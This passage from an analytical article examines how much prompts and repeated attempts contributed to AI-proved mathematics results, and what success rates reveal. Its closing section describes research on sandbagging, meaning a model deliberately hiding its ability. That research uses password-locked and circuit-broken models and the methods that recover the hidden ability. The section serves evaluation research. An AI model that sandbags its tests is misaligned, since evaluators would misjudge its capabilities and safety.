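| "Retry the strategy from your earlier attempt" | Yes, if they can judge which strategy is promising |
| The name of the data structure that the solution uses | Only if they could work out much of the solution |
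| "Prove that the value is √3" | Only as a guess |

The test has to consider how a person chose the hint as well as its wording. Anyone can write "Try induction", but a person who has seen the solution will write it only for problems where induction works. A fair experiment would fix the list of standard methods in advance, try each one on every problem and count all the attempts. Huang and Yang avoided this difficulty by removing the hints.

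Help that relies on expert judgement is harder to classify. OpenAI's staff didn't know the solutions to the First Proof problems, so their suggestions pass the test as stated, but they could have contributed mathematical insight. A stricter test is whether someone who couldn't judge the mathematics could have given the same help. The request to audit a proof passes this test, but the advice to retry a promising strategy passes only if a program can choose the strategy about as well as the staff did. Choosing the best of several finished proofs raises the same problem, even though it adds nothing to the prompt.

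The stricter version matters most for open problems. Nobody had a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture when the July 2026 prompt was written, so the prompt could not have drawn on a known solution. It could still have contained an expert's ideas about where to look for a proof.

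## The prompt behind the cycle double cover proof

On 10 July 2026, the day after GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra became generally available, OpenAI announced that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a well-known open problem in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The run used 64 subagents and took just under an hour, according to the announcement by OpenAI's Ethan Knight, quoted by the technology site KOCPC. OpenAI published the full prompt along with the proof. It is a seed prompt, which starts a long piece of work that the model then continues alone, so any human ideas that guided the run should be visible in its text.

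### The conjecture and its proof

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines between them, called edges. A cycle is a route along the edges that returns to its start without repeating any edge or any other vertex. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles that together include every edge exactly twice. The conjecture was that every graph has one unless it contains a bridge, an edge whose removal would cut part of the graph off from the rest. A bridge can't belong to any cycle, because a route that crosses it has no other way back.

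Take four vertices, A, B, C and D, with an edge between every pair. Three cycles cover the six edges twice:

- A–B–C–D–A
- A–B–D–C–A
- A–C–B–D–A

For example, the edge AB is in both cycles that begin A–B but not in the one that begins A–C. Oum (2026) notes in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* that no two cycles could cover this graph twice.

A cover for one small graph is easy to find, but the conjecture concerns all bridgeless graphs, however large. Most news reports called the problem 50 years old, but Zhang (2026), in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, cites a 1987 letter from the mathematician Bill Tutte as evidence that it is at least 80. Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture for several kinds of graph, including those that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing.

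OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is three pages long. It starts from the known fact that it is enough to consider graphs with three edges at every vertex. The aim is to give every edge two labels so that, at each vertex, any given label appears either twice or not at all. The edges with a given label then join up into cycles. Because each edge has two labels, it is in exactly two of these cycles. For the four-vertex graph, three labels are enough:

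| Edges | Labels |
|---|---|
| AB and CD | 0 and 1 |
| AC and BD | 0 and 2 |
| AD and BC | 1 and 2 |

The edges with label 0 are AB, BD, CD and AC, which form the cycle A–B–D–C–A. Labels 1 and 2 give the other two cycles.

Some graphs need more labels, so the proof uses eight, the strings of three bits. A theorem from the 1970s gives every edge one non-zero string so that the three strings at each vertex cancel out. The proof replaces each string with a pair of strings that differ by it. Suitable pairs are easy to choose at any single vertex, but the pairs chosen at the two ends of an edge may differ. A short argument in linear algebra shows that the pairs can be chosen to agree along every edge.

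OpenAI attributes the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. It also produced a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Spencer includes the Lean version in a reading list in *ai solves 50 year old maths problem*. Oum has rewritten the argument so that advanced undergraduates can follow it.

### What each clause supplies

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* is about 690 words long. Roughly a third of it states the task, nearly half explains how to manage the agents, about an eighth tells the model to keep going, and the rest limits web search.

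| Clause | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| Definitions and the exact statement to prove | Statement of the task |
| The assumption that an affirmative proof exists | A guess about the answer, and a demand for effort |
| No credit for partial results | Statement of the task, and a demand for effort |
| Up to 64 agents at once | Computing budget |
| A varied set of approaches, with examples | Procedure, and weak hints |
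| Not telling most agents which approach is ahead | Procedure |
| A register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea | Procedure |
| Rules for abandoning blocked routes | Procedure |
| A list of specific errors to check for | Procedure, and knowledge of the problem |
| At least eight hours of work | Demand for effort |
| Limits on web search | A limit on outside information, and a demand for effort |

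The opening definitions settle awkward cases. For example, two edges between the same vertices form a cycle, and the graph may be disconnected. This makes the model less likely to prove a slightly different theorem by mistake.

The assumption that a proof exists is harder to classify. Nobody knew that the conjecture was true, so OpenAI must have been guessing. The guess still saved work, since the agents didn't have to divide their time between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. In First Proof's second round, one system spent its attempt trying to disprove a true statement. If the conjecture had been false, though, the assumption would have made all 64 agents look for a proof that didn't exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* points out that the assumption also rules out the most likely honest answer, which is that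 the problem is open.

OpenAI also ruled out the results that a model could reach most easily, including proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks up to a fixed size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. For example, the strong embedding conjecture, which concerns how to draw graphs on surfaces, implies the cycle double cover conjecture. But it is still open, so a proof that relied on it would have left the cycle double cover conjecture unproved.

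The prompt's list of eleven kinds of approach comes closest to an ordinary mathematical hint. It includes "algebraic viewpoints", "flow formulations", embeddings and extremal arguments. A flow here is a set of edge labels that cancel out at every vertex, so two of the eleven items describe the proof the model found. But researchers have used flows on this problem since the 1970s, and the list also names several other standard approaches. Someone could have compiled it from a survey of the subject without knowing which approach would work.

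Under the rules for managing agents, one root agent directs the others. It groups them by the idea they are using and moves some to other ideas if too many share the same one. It marks a route as blocked when the route depends on an unproved step as hard as the original problem, and reopens it only if an agent proposes something new. Agents may exchange ideas only after developing them separately. Apart from the examples of approaches, these rules contain almost no graph theory and would suit many other open problems.

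Writing the list of errors required more knowledge of the problem. One item warns against counting a route as a cycle if it uses an edge more than once. If such routes counted, the conjecture would be trivial, because walking along each edge and back would cover every edge twice, even a bridge. Another item warns about reductions that introduce a bridge. Many proofs in graph theory simplify a graph and apply the theorem to the result, but this theorem doesn't apply to a graph with a bridge. These warnings describe wrong proofs, so they could help an agent reject a bad argument without showing it how to build a good one.

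The prompt comes closest to the actual proof where it requires the root agent to reject any claim that an "unproved global compatibility statement" is routine. The main difficulty in the final proof is a statement of this kind, that the choices made at separate vertices can agree along every edge. The instruction identifies where an argument based on local choices is likely to fail, but gives no method for completing one. It may reflect a common problem with such arguments.

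The prompt required the model to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up", but the model finished in under one. The requirement may have kept it from giving up early, or it may have had no effect. The root agent may also have counted the combined working time of all 64 agents, which could have been far more than eight hours.

The web search rules allowed the model to look up background and named theorems, but not a solution to the conjecture or whether it was still open. This makes it less likely that the model copied someone's recent work, but it could still have used what it learned in training.

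Parts of the prompt are inconsistent with each other or with the task. One passage tells the root agent to report its strongest partial derivation if no proof survives checking, but a later passage forbids it to return any partial result. The search rule refers to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", although the task was not a benchmark. OpenAI may have adapted a general template and added stricter instructions at the end. If so, it tailored less of the prompt to this problem than the prompt's length suggests.

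### Effort or search strategy

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks most of the prompt is meant to make the model put in the effort the problem needs. He calls this "scaffolding", meaning supporting text in the prompt rather than a program around the model. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, which quotes him, reports that many mathematicians have seen models avoid looking for a new proof by pointing to people's failed attempts.

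"Most" is an overstatement by word count. Direct orders to keep going make up about 12% of the prompt, or about 30% with every other clause that discourages giving up, such as the refusal of partial results. Sutherland's description is more accurate if it also covers the rules for launching new rounds and keeping several routes open, which increase the amount of work the model does as well as changing the kind.

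The proof gives some support to his view. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, called it "short, elementary, and could have been discovered in the 1980s". According to The Decoder, Bloom suspects that people missed it because the most natural choice of labels fails. A mathematician who tried that choice might have concluded that the problem was too hard for such a simple method, whereas an AI system would keep trying small variations. If so, the model mainly needed standard tools and persistence.

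Bloom also traced the main ideas at least as far back as a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's proof doesn't cite. He assumes that this earlier work was a big influence. The prompt doesn't mention it, so if he is right, the model got the strategy from its training or background reading. His account of how the model found the proof is a guess, because OpenAI released the prompt and the finished proof but not the agents' work in between.

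Other readers paid more attention to the search strategy. mNovak, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, noted that much of the prompt consists of strategies a model should eventually work out for itself, and compared them to telling GPT-4 to think step by step, an instruction that later models no longer needed. Another commenter, kypro, suggested that the model doesn't already search this way because a very broad search produces poor results for a long time, which would make it bad advice for most problems. If so, a default that suits everyday questions could hide what the model can do on a hard one, and the prompt would be changing the default rather than adding a skill.

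ankit219 thought the error list probably came from earlier false proofs, and geraneum also wondered whether OpenAI was trying to prevent mistakes from previous attempts. This is conjecture, since an expert could have written the list by thinking about the definitions, and several of its items are common mistakes. But if the commenters are right, the prompt included lessons from runs that OpenAI did not describe. The successful run would then be the last stage of a longer search in which people read the failures and revised the instructions, and "under an hour" would understate the work behind the proof.

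### Other problems and other workflows

Nikolay Ulyanov soon used a similar prompt on a related problem, Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture. Ulyanov (2026) gives a proof in *Graph Puzzles III.1*, with a version in Lean, and credits it essentially to GPT-5.6 Pro. The conjecture concerns a closed route that uses every edge of a graph once, where every vertex has at least four edges. It states that the edges can be split into cycles so that no cycle contains two consecutive edges of the route.

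GPT-5.6 Pro needed two iterations of the prompt and "a couple of additional hints", which the paper doesn't describe. The result shows that the general approach could work on a second problem, but not that the prompt was necessary, since Ulyanov doesn't report a run without it. The second problem was also closely related to the first. Both proofs label edges with strings of bits, and Ulyanov cites OpenAI's proof, so that proof may have helped as much as the published prompt.

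A case from theoretical computer science suggests that the exact instructions may matter less. Scientific American describes two papers, one by Ragavan and the other by Ananth and Sahai, that appeared on the same day, addressed the same open question, and credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. The researchers worked separately and used different workflows. Two successes would be surprising if only one carefully designed workflow could produce such ideas. But they don't show how many other workflows failed, and experts chose the question and wrote the instructions in both cases.

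### Evidence from controlled experiments

Nobody seems to have published an ablation of OpenAI's prompt. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that remove similar features from other systems.

In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold for mathematical research that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold normally writes a new prompt for each step, separating results it has checked from ideas it is still exploring and listing what remains to be proved. One ablation replaced these with fixed prompts that presented the same information in the same way every time. Miao and colleagues ran this and four other ablations on an open problem about how quickly algorithms can minimise certain functions. A model and a human expert each scored the results from 0 to 7.

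| Version | Model's score | Human's score | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7 | 6 | 18.5 |
| Fixed prompts | 6 | 5 | 14.7 |
| Fixed order of steps | 6 | 4 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary critique in place of its method for refining claims | 5 | 3 | 20.6 |
| One pass through each step | 3 | 3 | 8.0 |
| No targeted rechecking after a revision | 3 | 2 | 14.3 |
| No scaffold, five answers with critiques between them | 3 | 3 | 12.1 |
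| No scaffold, one answer | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |

Switching to fixed prompts lowered each judge's score by only one point, which could easily be luck, since each version produced a single submission on a single problem. Scores fell further when the system was allowed only one pass, which fits OpenAI's instruction not to stop after the first wave of attempts, but that version also used less than half as many tokens as the full system. More computation alone doesn't explain the full system's score, because five answers with critiques used 12.1 million tokens and scored no better than the single pass.

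Miao and colleagues also tested a short general instruction on 51 theorems that mathematicians had already proved. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 when the prompt asked only for a proof, and 14 when the prompt also told it to draft, check and revise its proof. The full scaffold completed 20. A gain of three theorems is too small to show that the instruction helped, and the results suggest that telling a strong model to check its work may achieve less than organising a search around the model.

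The scaffold completed 18 of the same theorems without the web, 20 with access to abstracts of earlier papers, and 29 with the live web, where it could sometimes find the published proof. Limiting web search probably mattered less for the cycle double cover conjecture, which had no published proof to find, though related papers could still have helped.

Ansatz, the scaffold in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, has several features that resemble OpenAI's instructions. Parallel agents work on a problem while a separate agent checks their claims. A curator keeps a record of approaches and marks some as blocked or dead. On the ten problems from First Proof's second round, the full system solved ten by the study's own criterion. The ablations all used five parallel agents:

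| Feature removed | Nearest clause in OpenAI's prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| The structured record of accepted facts | None | 8 |
| The record of approaches and its curator | The register of approaches | 7 |
| The separate verifier | Adversarial checking | 6 |
| Advice on strategy | Directions from the root agent | 6 |

These gaps probably exaggerate what each feature contributes. The full system's total includes a partial result on one problem, and the reported results include continued searches. The judges were models rather than experts. With only ten problems, the difference between six and eight means little.

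The evidence for separate checking is stronger. When agents reviewed their own work, they rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh verifier examined 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20, or nearly 10%. The sample was not random, but self-review that rejects so few submissions is a weak check. This supports OpenAI's use of adversarial agents, whether or not the specific list of errors helped.

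OpenAI's clause on independence is based on the assumption that agents who know the favoured approach will all adopt it. Ann, Liu and Tan studied this in *The Interaction Tax* (2026) with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation tasks, where a program scored each solution. After agents read each other's complete solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 within one round. They tended to stay close to the first solution they saw.

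This harmed teams that combined different models. In three methods where agents read each other's work, these teams scored 0.024 to 0.078 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they would have by working independently. Teams of copies of one model scored 0.012 to 0.051 higher. Ann and colleagues explain that copies of one model start from similar solutions, so they have less variety to lose.

OpenAI's agents were presumably all copies of one model, so this result doesn't clearly support keeping them apart. But the prompt gave them different approaches to create variety, and they would have lost that variety if they had then adopted the same approach. Wen and colleagues' agents also improved faster when they started from different directions. Neither experiment involved proofs, and the models in Ann and colleagues' study are much older than GPT-5.6 Sol.

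The same study offers some indirect support for the error list. In one task, agents had to choose items without exceeding a weight limit. When mixed teams debated their solutions, they produced a valid one in all ten runs, while teams using a single model did so in two out of ten. In another task, agents had to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced. The mixed teams produced no valid solutions in ten runs, while the single-model teams produced six. Excess weight is easy to find and fix, but three evenly spaced numbers can be hard to spot in a long list. Naming the likely errors in advance may make faults in a proof easier to find, though nobody has tested this.

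### What an ablation would require

Outside researchers could test the prompt directly because GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra is publicly available, unlike the internal model behind the October 2026 papers in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). They could compare results from the full prompt with results from the bare statement of the conjecture, using the same number of agents and the same computing budget. They could also test versions that leave out the assumption that a proof exists, the examples of approaches, the error list or the demand for eight hours.

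They would have to block access to the published proof and use the original weights, since a later model may have seen the proof in training. They would also need to run each version of the prompt many times. If the full prompt worked in one run out of ten and the bare statement in one out of a hundred, both would most likely fail in a single run, and the tenfold difference would go unnoticed.

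## Success rates behind published AI proofs

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a short prompt containing a problem that had been open for about 60 years, and the model returned a proof. His prompt was far simpler than the instructions OpenAI used for the cycle double cover conjecture three months later. But people heard about both prompts because they had worked, and we can't judge a model's ability from these successes without knowing how often similar attempts fail.

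### Price's prompt

The proof solved problem 1196 on a website of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are finite or infinite sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each number a contributes 1/(a log a) to a set's score, so this set scores about 0.16. Erdős guessed that if a primitive set contains only numbers larger than x, the highest possible score falls to 1 as x grows. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had proved a related conjecture, tried to prove this one and got stuck, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*.

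A commenter posted the prompt in pr337h4m's Hacker News discussion, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The prompt is 50 words long, excluding the problem itself. It tells the model not to search the internet and describes the task as a test of how well the model can write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". It asks for a "full unconditional proof or disproof", meaning one that doesn't rely on unproved conjectures, and ends with a reminder that the argument may need creative and novel elements. The model thought for 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

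The prompt contains no strategy, list of approaches or warnings about likely errors. Unlike the July prompt, it doesn't tell the model to assume the statement is true. But calling the problem a test might suggest that it has an answer, and the ban on searching kept the model from looking up whether anyone had solved it. One commenter thought the ban mattered most, because the model might otherwise have decided the problem was impossible. Another pointed out that the model had been trained on text from the internet anyway.

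Price didn't know the problem's history when he entered it, so the mathematical ideas can't have come from him. Terence Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, whereas the model used a formula well known in related areas. Experts became involved only after the model had produced the proof, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who sometimes works with Price, realised it was special and alerted them. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. Without that effort, a correct proof might have been counted as a failure.

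The proof is good evidence that the model had the ability, but not that it could use that ability reliably. Price said he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes", and Scientific American doesn't report how many he had tried. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems. The pass@k formula also applies to single attempts at different problems, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If a user posted only the success, the prompt would seem remarkably effective.

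Hacker News readers who tried the same prompt got mixed results. One got a claimed proof of a slightly stronger theorem from GPT-5.5 Pro, a newer model, after 17 minutes. Another got a proof after 20 minutes but couldn't tell whether it was right. A third got an answer with no visible thinking, and a fourth, on the free plan, didn't get close to a solution. These runs used different models, and Price's solution was already online, so the missing success rate can't be estimated from them.

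### Counting the failures

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems. In early 2026, it showed success rates of 1 to 2%, mostly on easier problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports these figures alongside the solution of problem 281, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open mathematical problem. Tao also warned that people rarely publish negative results, while positive ones go viral.

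An average rate can hide large differences between problems. If a model solves 15 of 100 easier problems and none of 900 harder ones, its overall rate is 1.5%, which describes neither group. Leaving out half of the harder problems would raise the rate to 2.7% with no change in the model.

Failures also matter when people cite a success as proof that models are improving. One Hacker News commenter argued that people had already tried all the Erdős problems on earlier models, so Price's result showed that models had become stronger. Another replied that an earlier model might have been able to produce the proof with the right prompt or more luck. Models clearly did improve during 2026, but one new success is weak evidence of that without a record of how often people had tried older models.

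Selective reporting can make an ordinary prompt look unusually effective. If someone tries 20 differently worded prompts on a problem, and each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work. If the user publishes only that one, readers may credit its wording, although the same prompt would still have a 95% chance of failing on a second run.

Companies can afford many more attempts than amateurs can. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and put the cost at less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them, and wanted to see the prompts. A month later, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried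 about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of about 2%. If the rumour is right and each failure also cost $2,000, OpenAI spent about $100,000 for every solution.

The list of attempts is clearer for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that OpenAI's model solved in September. OpenAI said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that it had set the model on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. In that statement, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the six Millennium Prize problems open at the time.

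OpenAI began this effort after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about their work had reached the company. OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data. Even so, a rumour that a problem has been solved can help a company decide where to spend its computing budget, even if no prompt mentions it.

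### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. This time it also gave the number of attempts, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had been given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 families as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases, and that 42% come with a complete proof in Lean. The success rate depends on whether it includes special cases and results without a complete Lean proof.

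| What counts as a success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | About 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

The last figure will rise as OpenAI adds more Lean proofs, and a result without one may still be correct. These rates are remarkable for open research problems. One result was a partial advance on the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

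Corrections have changed the rates very little. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Even if the three withdrawn papers belonged to three different families, removing them would lower the overall rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%. Fortnow notes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", so more corrections may follow.

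OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which would have meant 1,800 results from 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues point out the difference between 45% and 9.3% but don't explain it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release, doesn't explain it either. Stricter counting probably isn't the cause, because the 9.3% already includes partial results.

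The most likely explanation is that the earlier figure came from a smaller set of problems that suited the model better. Suppose, for example, that OpenAI began with 300 promising problems and solved 135 of them, or 45%. The other 237 results would then have come from the remaining 3,700 problems, a rate of 6.4%, and the same model's overall rate would have been 9.3%.

A problem's fame seems to be a poor predictor of whether the model could solve it. The results include 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. OpenAI may have spent more computation on famous problems, or the model may have had more earlier work on them to build on.

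Counting the failed attempts also raises the computation per result. OpenAI estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed attempts took as much on average, the whole project used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result and 51 per full solution.

### One agent and one prompt

OpenAI said that almost all the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Three hours of computation is also too little for a team like the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. Most of these problems therefore didn't need the July proof's setup, in which a root agent directed dozens of others. But OpenAI says the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues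 infer that it took far more computation.

A single prompt can be complex, as the long July prompt shows. Readers also can't tell from the phrase "single prompt" how many times OpenAI ran the model on each problem. If OpenAI ran it ten times on each and all the problems were equally hard, a success rate of just under 1% per run would be enough to solve 9.3% of them.

OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results, according to Leech and colleagues, and all ten were for successes. If OpenAI used the same wording for all 4,000 problems, the wording can't explain why the model solved some and not others. If staff tailored the prompts, some may have contained hints, and the ten published prompts can't rule that out for the other 362.

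Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. An instruction to assume that the statement was true, like the one in July, would have steered the model away from them. For these problems, OpenAI probably either left open whether to prove or disprove the statement, as Price did, or guessed that it was false and asked for a counterexample.

Price's success and the October release both weaken the case for elaborate prompts, but neither provides a comparison of short and long prompts on the same problem. Tao thinks problem 1196 may have been easier than people expected, and the October model was newer than the one that produced the July proof. A stronger model may need less instruction, though a longer prompt could still help with problems near the limit of its ability. If better prompts raised the success rate from 9% to 12%, they would add 120 results from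 4,000 problems, but readers could not tell from a list of successes alone whether the prompts caused the increase.

### What mathematicians asked laboratories to disclose

A week before the October release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI laboratories for much of this missing information. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of the members about creating an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. Its members accept no payment for the work.

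AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. The group asks laboratories to explain how they came to use AI on each problem they solve. When laboratories release many results at once, it also asks them to report how they chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty their models failed to solve. These disclosures would reveal unreported failures and the selection of promising problems. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, but it followed only some of it.

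| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| The name of the model | Described it as "an internal frontier model" |
| The prompts for each result | Published them for ten results |
| A summary of the reasoning behind each result | Published ten summaries |
| The time taken and estimated cost of each result | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, averaging about three hours |
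| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Published complete Lean proofs for 42% of results and promised more |
| A repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| An end to testing advanced problems on closed models | Continued, saying that such tests were important |

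The total number of attempts was the most useful disclosure for judging the model's ability, because it let readers calculate a success rate. A list of all 4,000 problems and their outcomes would also show which kinds of problem the model failed on. The reasoning summaries and prompts are less informative, because OpenAI published so few of them.

The disagreement over closed models also affects how far outsiders can check a success rate. OpenAI argues that testing its internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists, and says it is working to release the model responsibly. Until it does, other researchers can check the proofs but can't rerun the prompts to see how often they work. With access to the model and the full list of problems, they could repeat a random sample of the attempts, including failures, and compare different prompts on the same problems.

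## Tests with deliberately hidden capabilities

When OpenAI's model failed on one of the 4,000 problems, nobody could tell whether it was unable to solve the problem or just needed a different prompt. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. They then try different methods of eliciting the ability without the password, and compare the results with the model's performance with the password to measure how much each method recovers.

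### How to lock a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced this design. They were worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, since this could make a dangerous model look safe. To lock a model's programming ability, they did the following:

1. They fine-tuned a strong coding model, DeepSeek-7B, on solutions written by GPT-4.
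2. They fine-tuned a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, to imitate the strong one, so that it at least attempted the problems.
3. They trained a fresh copy of DeepSeek-7B to imitate the strong model when the password was present and the weak one when it was absent.

The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. It worked only because of the training, though it looks like an ordinary demand for effort. Most of the training examples with weak answers had a different sentence in its place, which taught the model to respond only to the password.

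Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if a reasonable prompt can bring it out, where "reasonable" means that the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary isn't. The password is reasonable too, since it contains no information about how to solve any problem.

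### What a few examples recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without the password.

| Task | Number of problems | Good examples needed to recover most of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining what is wrong with a piece of code | 3,726 | A few, but scores stayed well below those with the password |
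| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred |

One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been there. Multiple-choice questions probably needed more examples because a single-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. When the researchers locked both code and mathematics in one model, examples from either subject helped to restore the other, even if the two had different passwords.

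Fine-tuning did worse when the examples were poor. When trained on solutions by Llama-7B, a mediocre model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. This matters when a model's abilities exceed those of any available demonstrator, human or machine.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can write a good solution but a program can recognise one. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the model's ability to write and criticise code. It did much worse on mathematics when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems, because there were few correct solutions to reward. Sun and colleagues had the same problem with their factory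 puzzles, though nobody had deliberately made their model fail.

### The Elicitation Game

These locks were a poor test of prompting because they were not built to resist it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made a stronger lock with circuit-breaking. Ordinary locking trains only the model's output. Circuit-breaking adds a second round of training that also changes the model's internal activity when the password is absent, so that it no longer resembles the activity behind a good answer.

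The researchers compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. Prompting recovered the hidden ability to answer multiple-choice questions from both kinds of locked model, while steering failed. On a programming task, prompting failed on the circuit-broken models, and only fine-tuning recovered their ability. They concluded that evaluators should fine-tune if they can, and that combining methods seems to help.

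In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested several methods on two models from *The Elicitation Game*. Both were locked versions of Mistral, one made from the base model and one from the instruction-following version. Two of the methods used only the prompt. Few-shot prompting put five correctly answered questions before the new one. Prefilling began the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to giving the correct answer, much as the "Okay" opening started a base model reasoning.

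| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked instruction model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken instruction model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
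| Training only selected attention heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

The questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Both prompting methods worked on the ordinary locks. On the circuit-broken base model, prefilling the answer recovered the ability, but giving five examples scored barely above guessing, so a tester who tried only the examples would have reported that the model had almost no ability. Neither method worked on the circuit-broken instruction model. That result is less favourable than the original one, possibly because Hofstätter and colleagues used different prompts.

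Fine-tuning did worse than prompting on both password-locked models, but the models were probably trained too little for this to be a fair test of the advice to fine-tune. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues used only four training examples, all from MMLU, the test on which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds. Results also varied widely between runs.

The last row shows the researchers' own method, which trains only the attention heads whose activity had become least coordinated with that of related heads. Attention heads are the parts of a model that move information between tokens. The method's best score on the circuit-broken instruction model was 39.2%, compared with about 50% for the same type of model with an ordinary lock. Some of the ability probably stayed hidden under every method in the table.

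### Steering after all

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering had failed because researchers did it the wrong way. The usual method adds a fixed amount to the model's activity along some direction. Theirs sets the activity along that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly:

new h = h − (h·v)v + t\*v

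Here h is the model's activity at one layer, v is the direction that best separates honest from locked answers, and t\* is the honest value.

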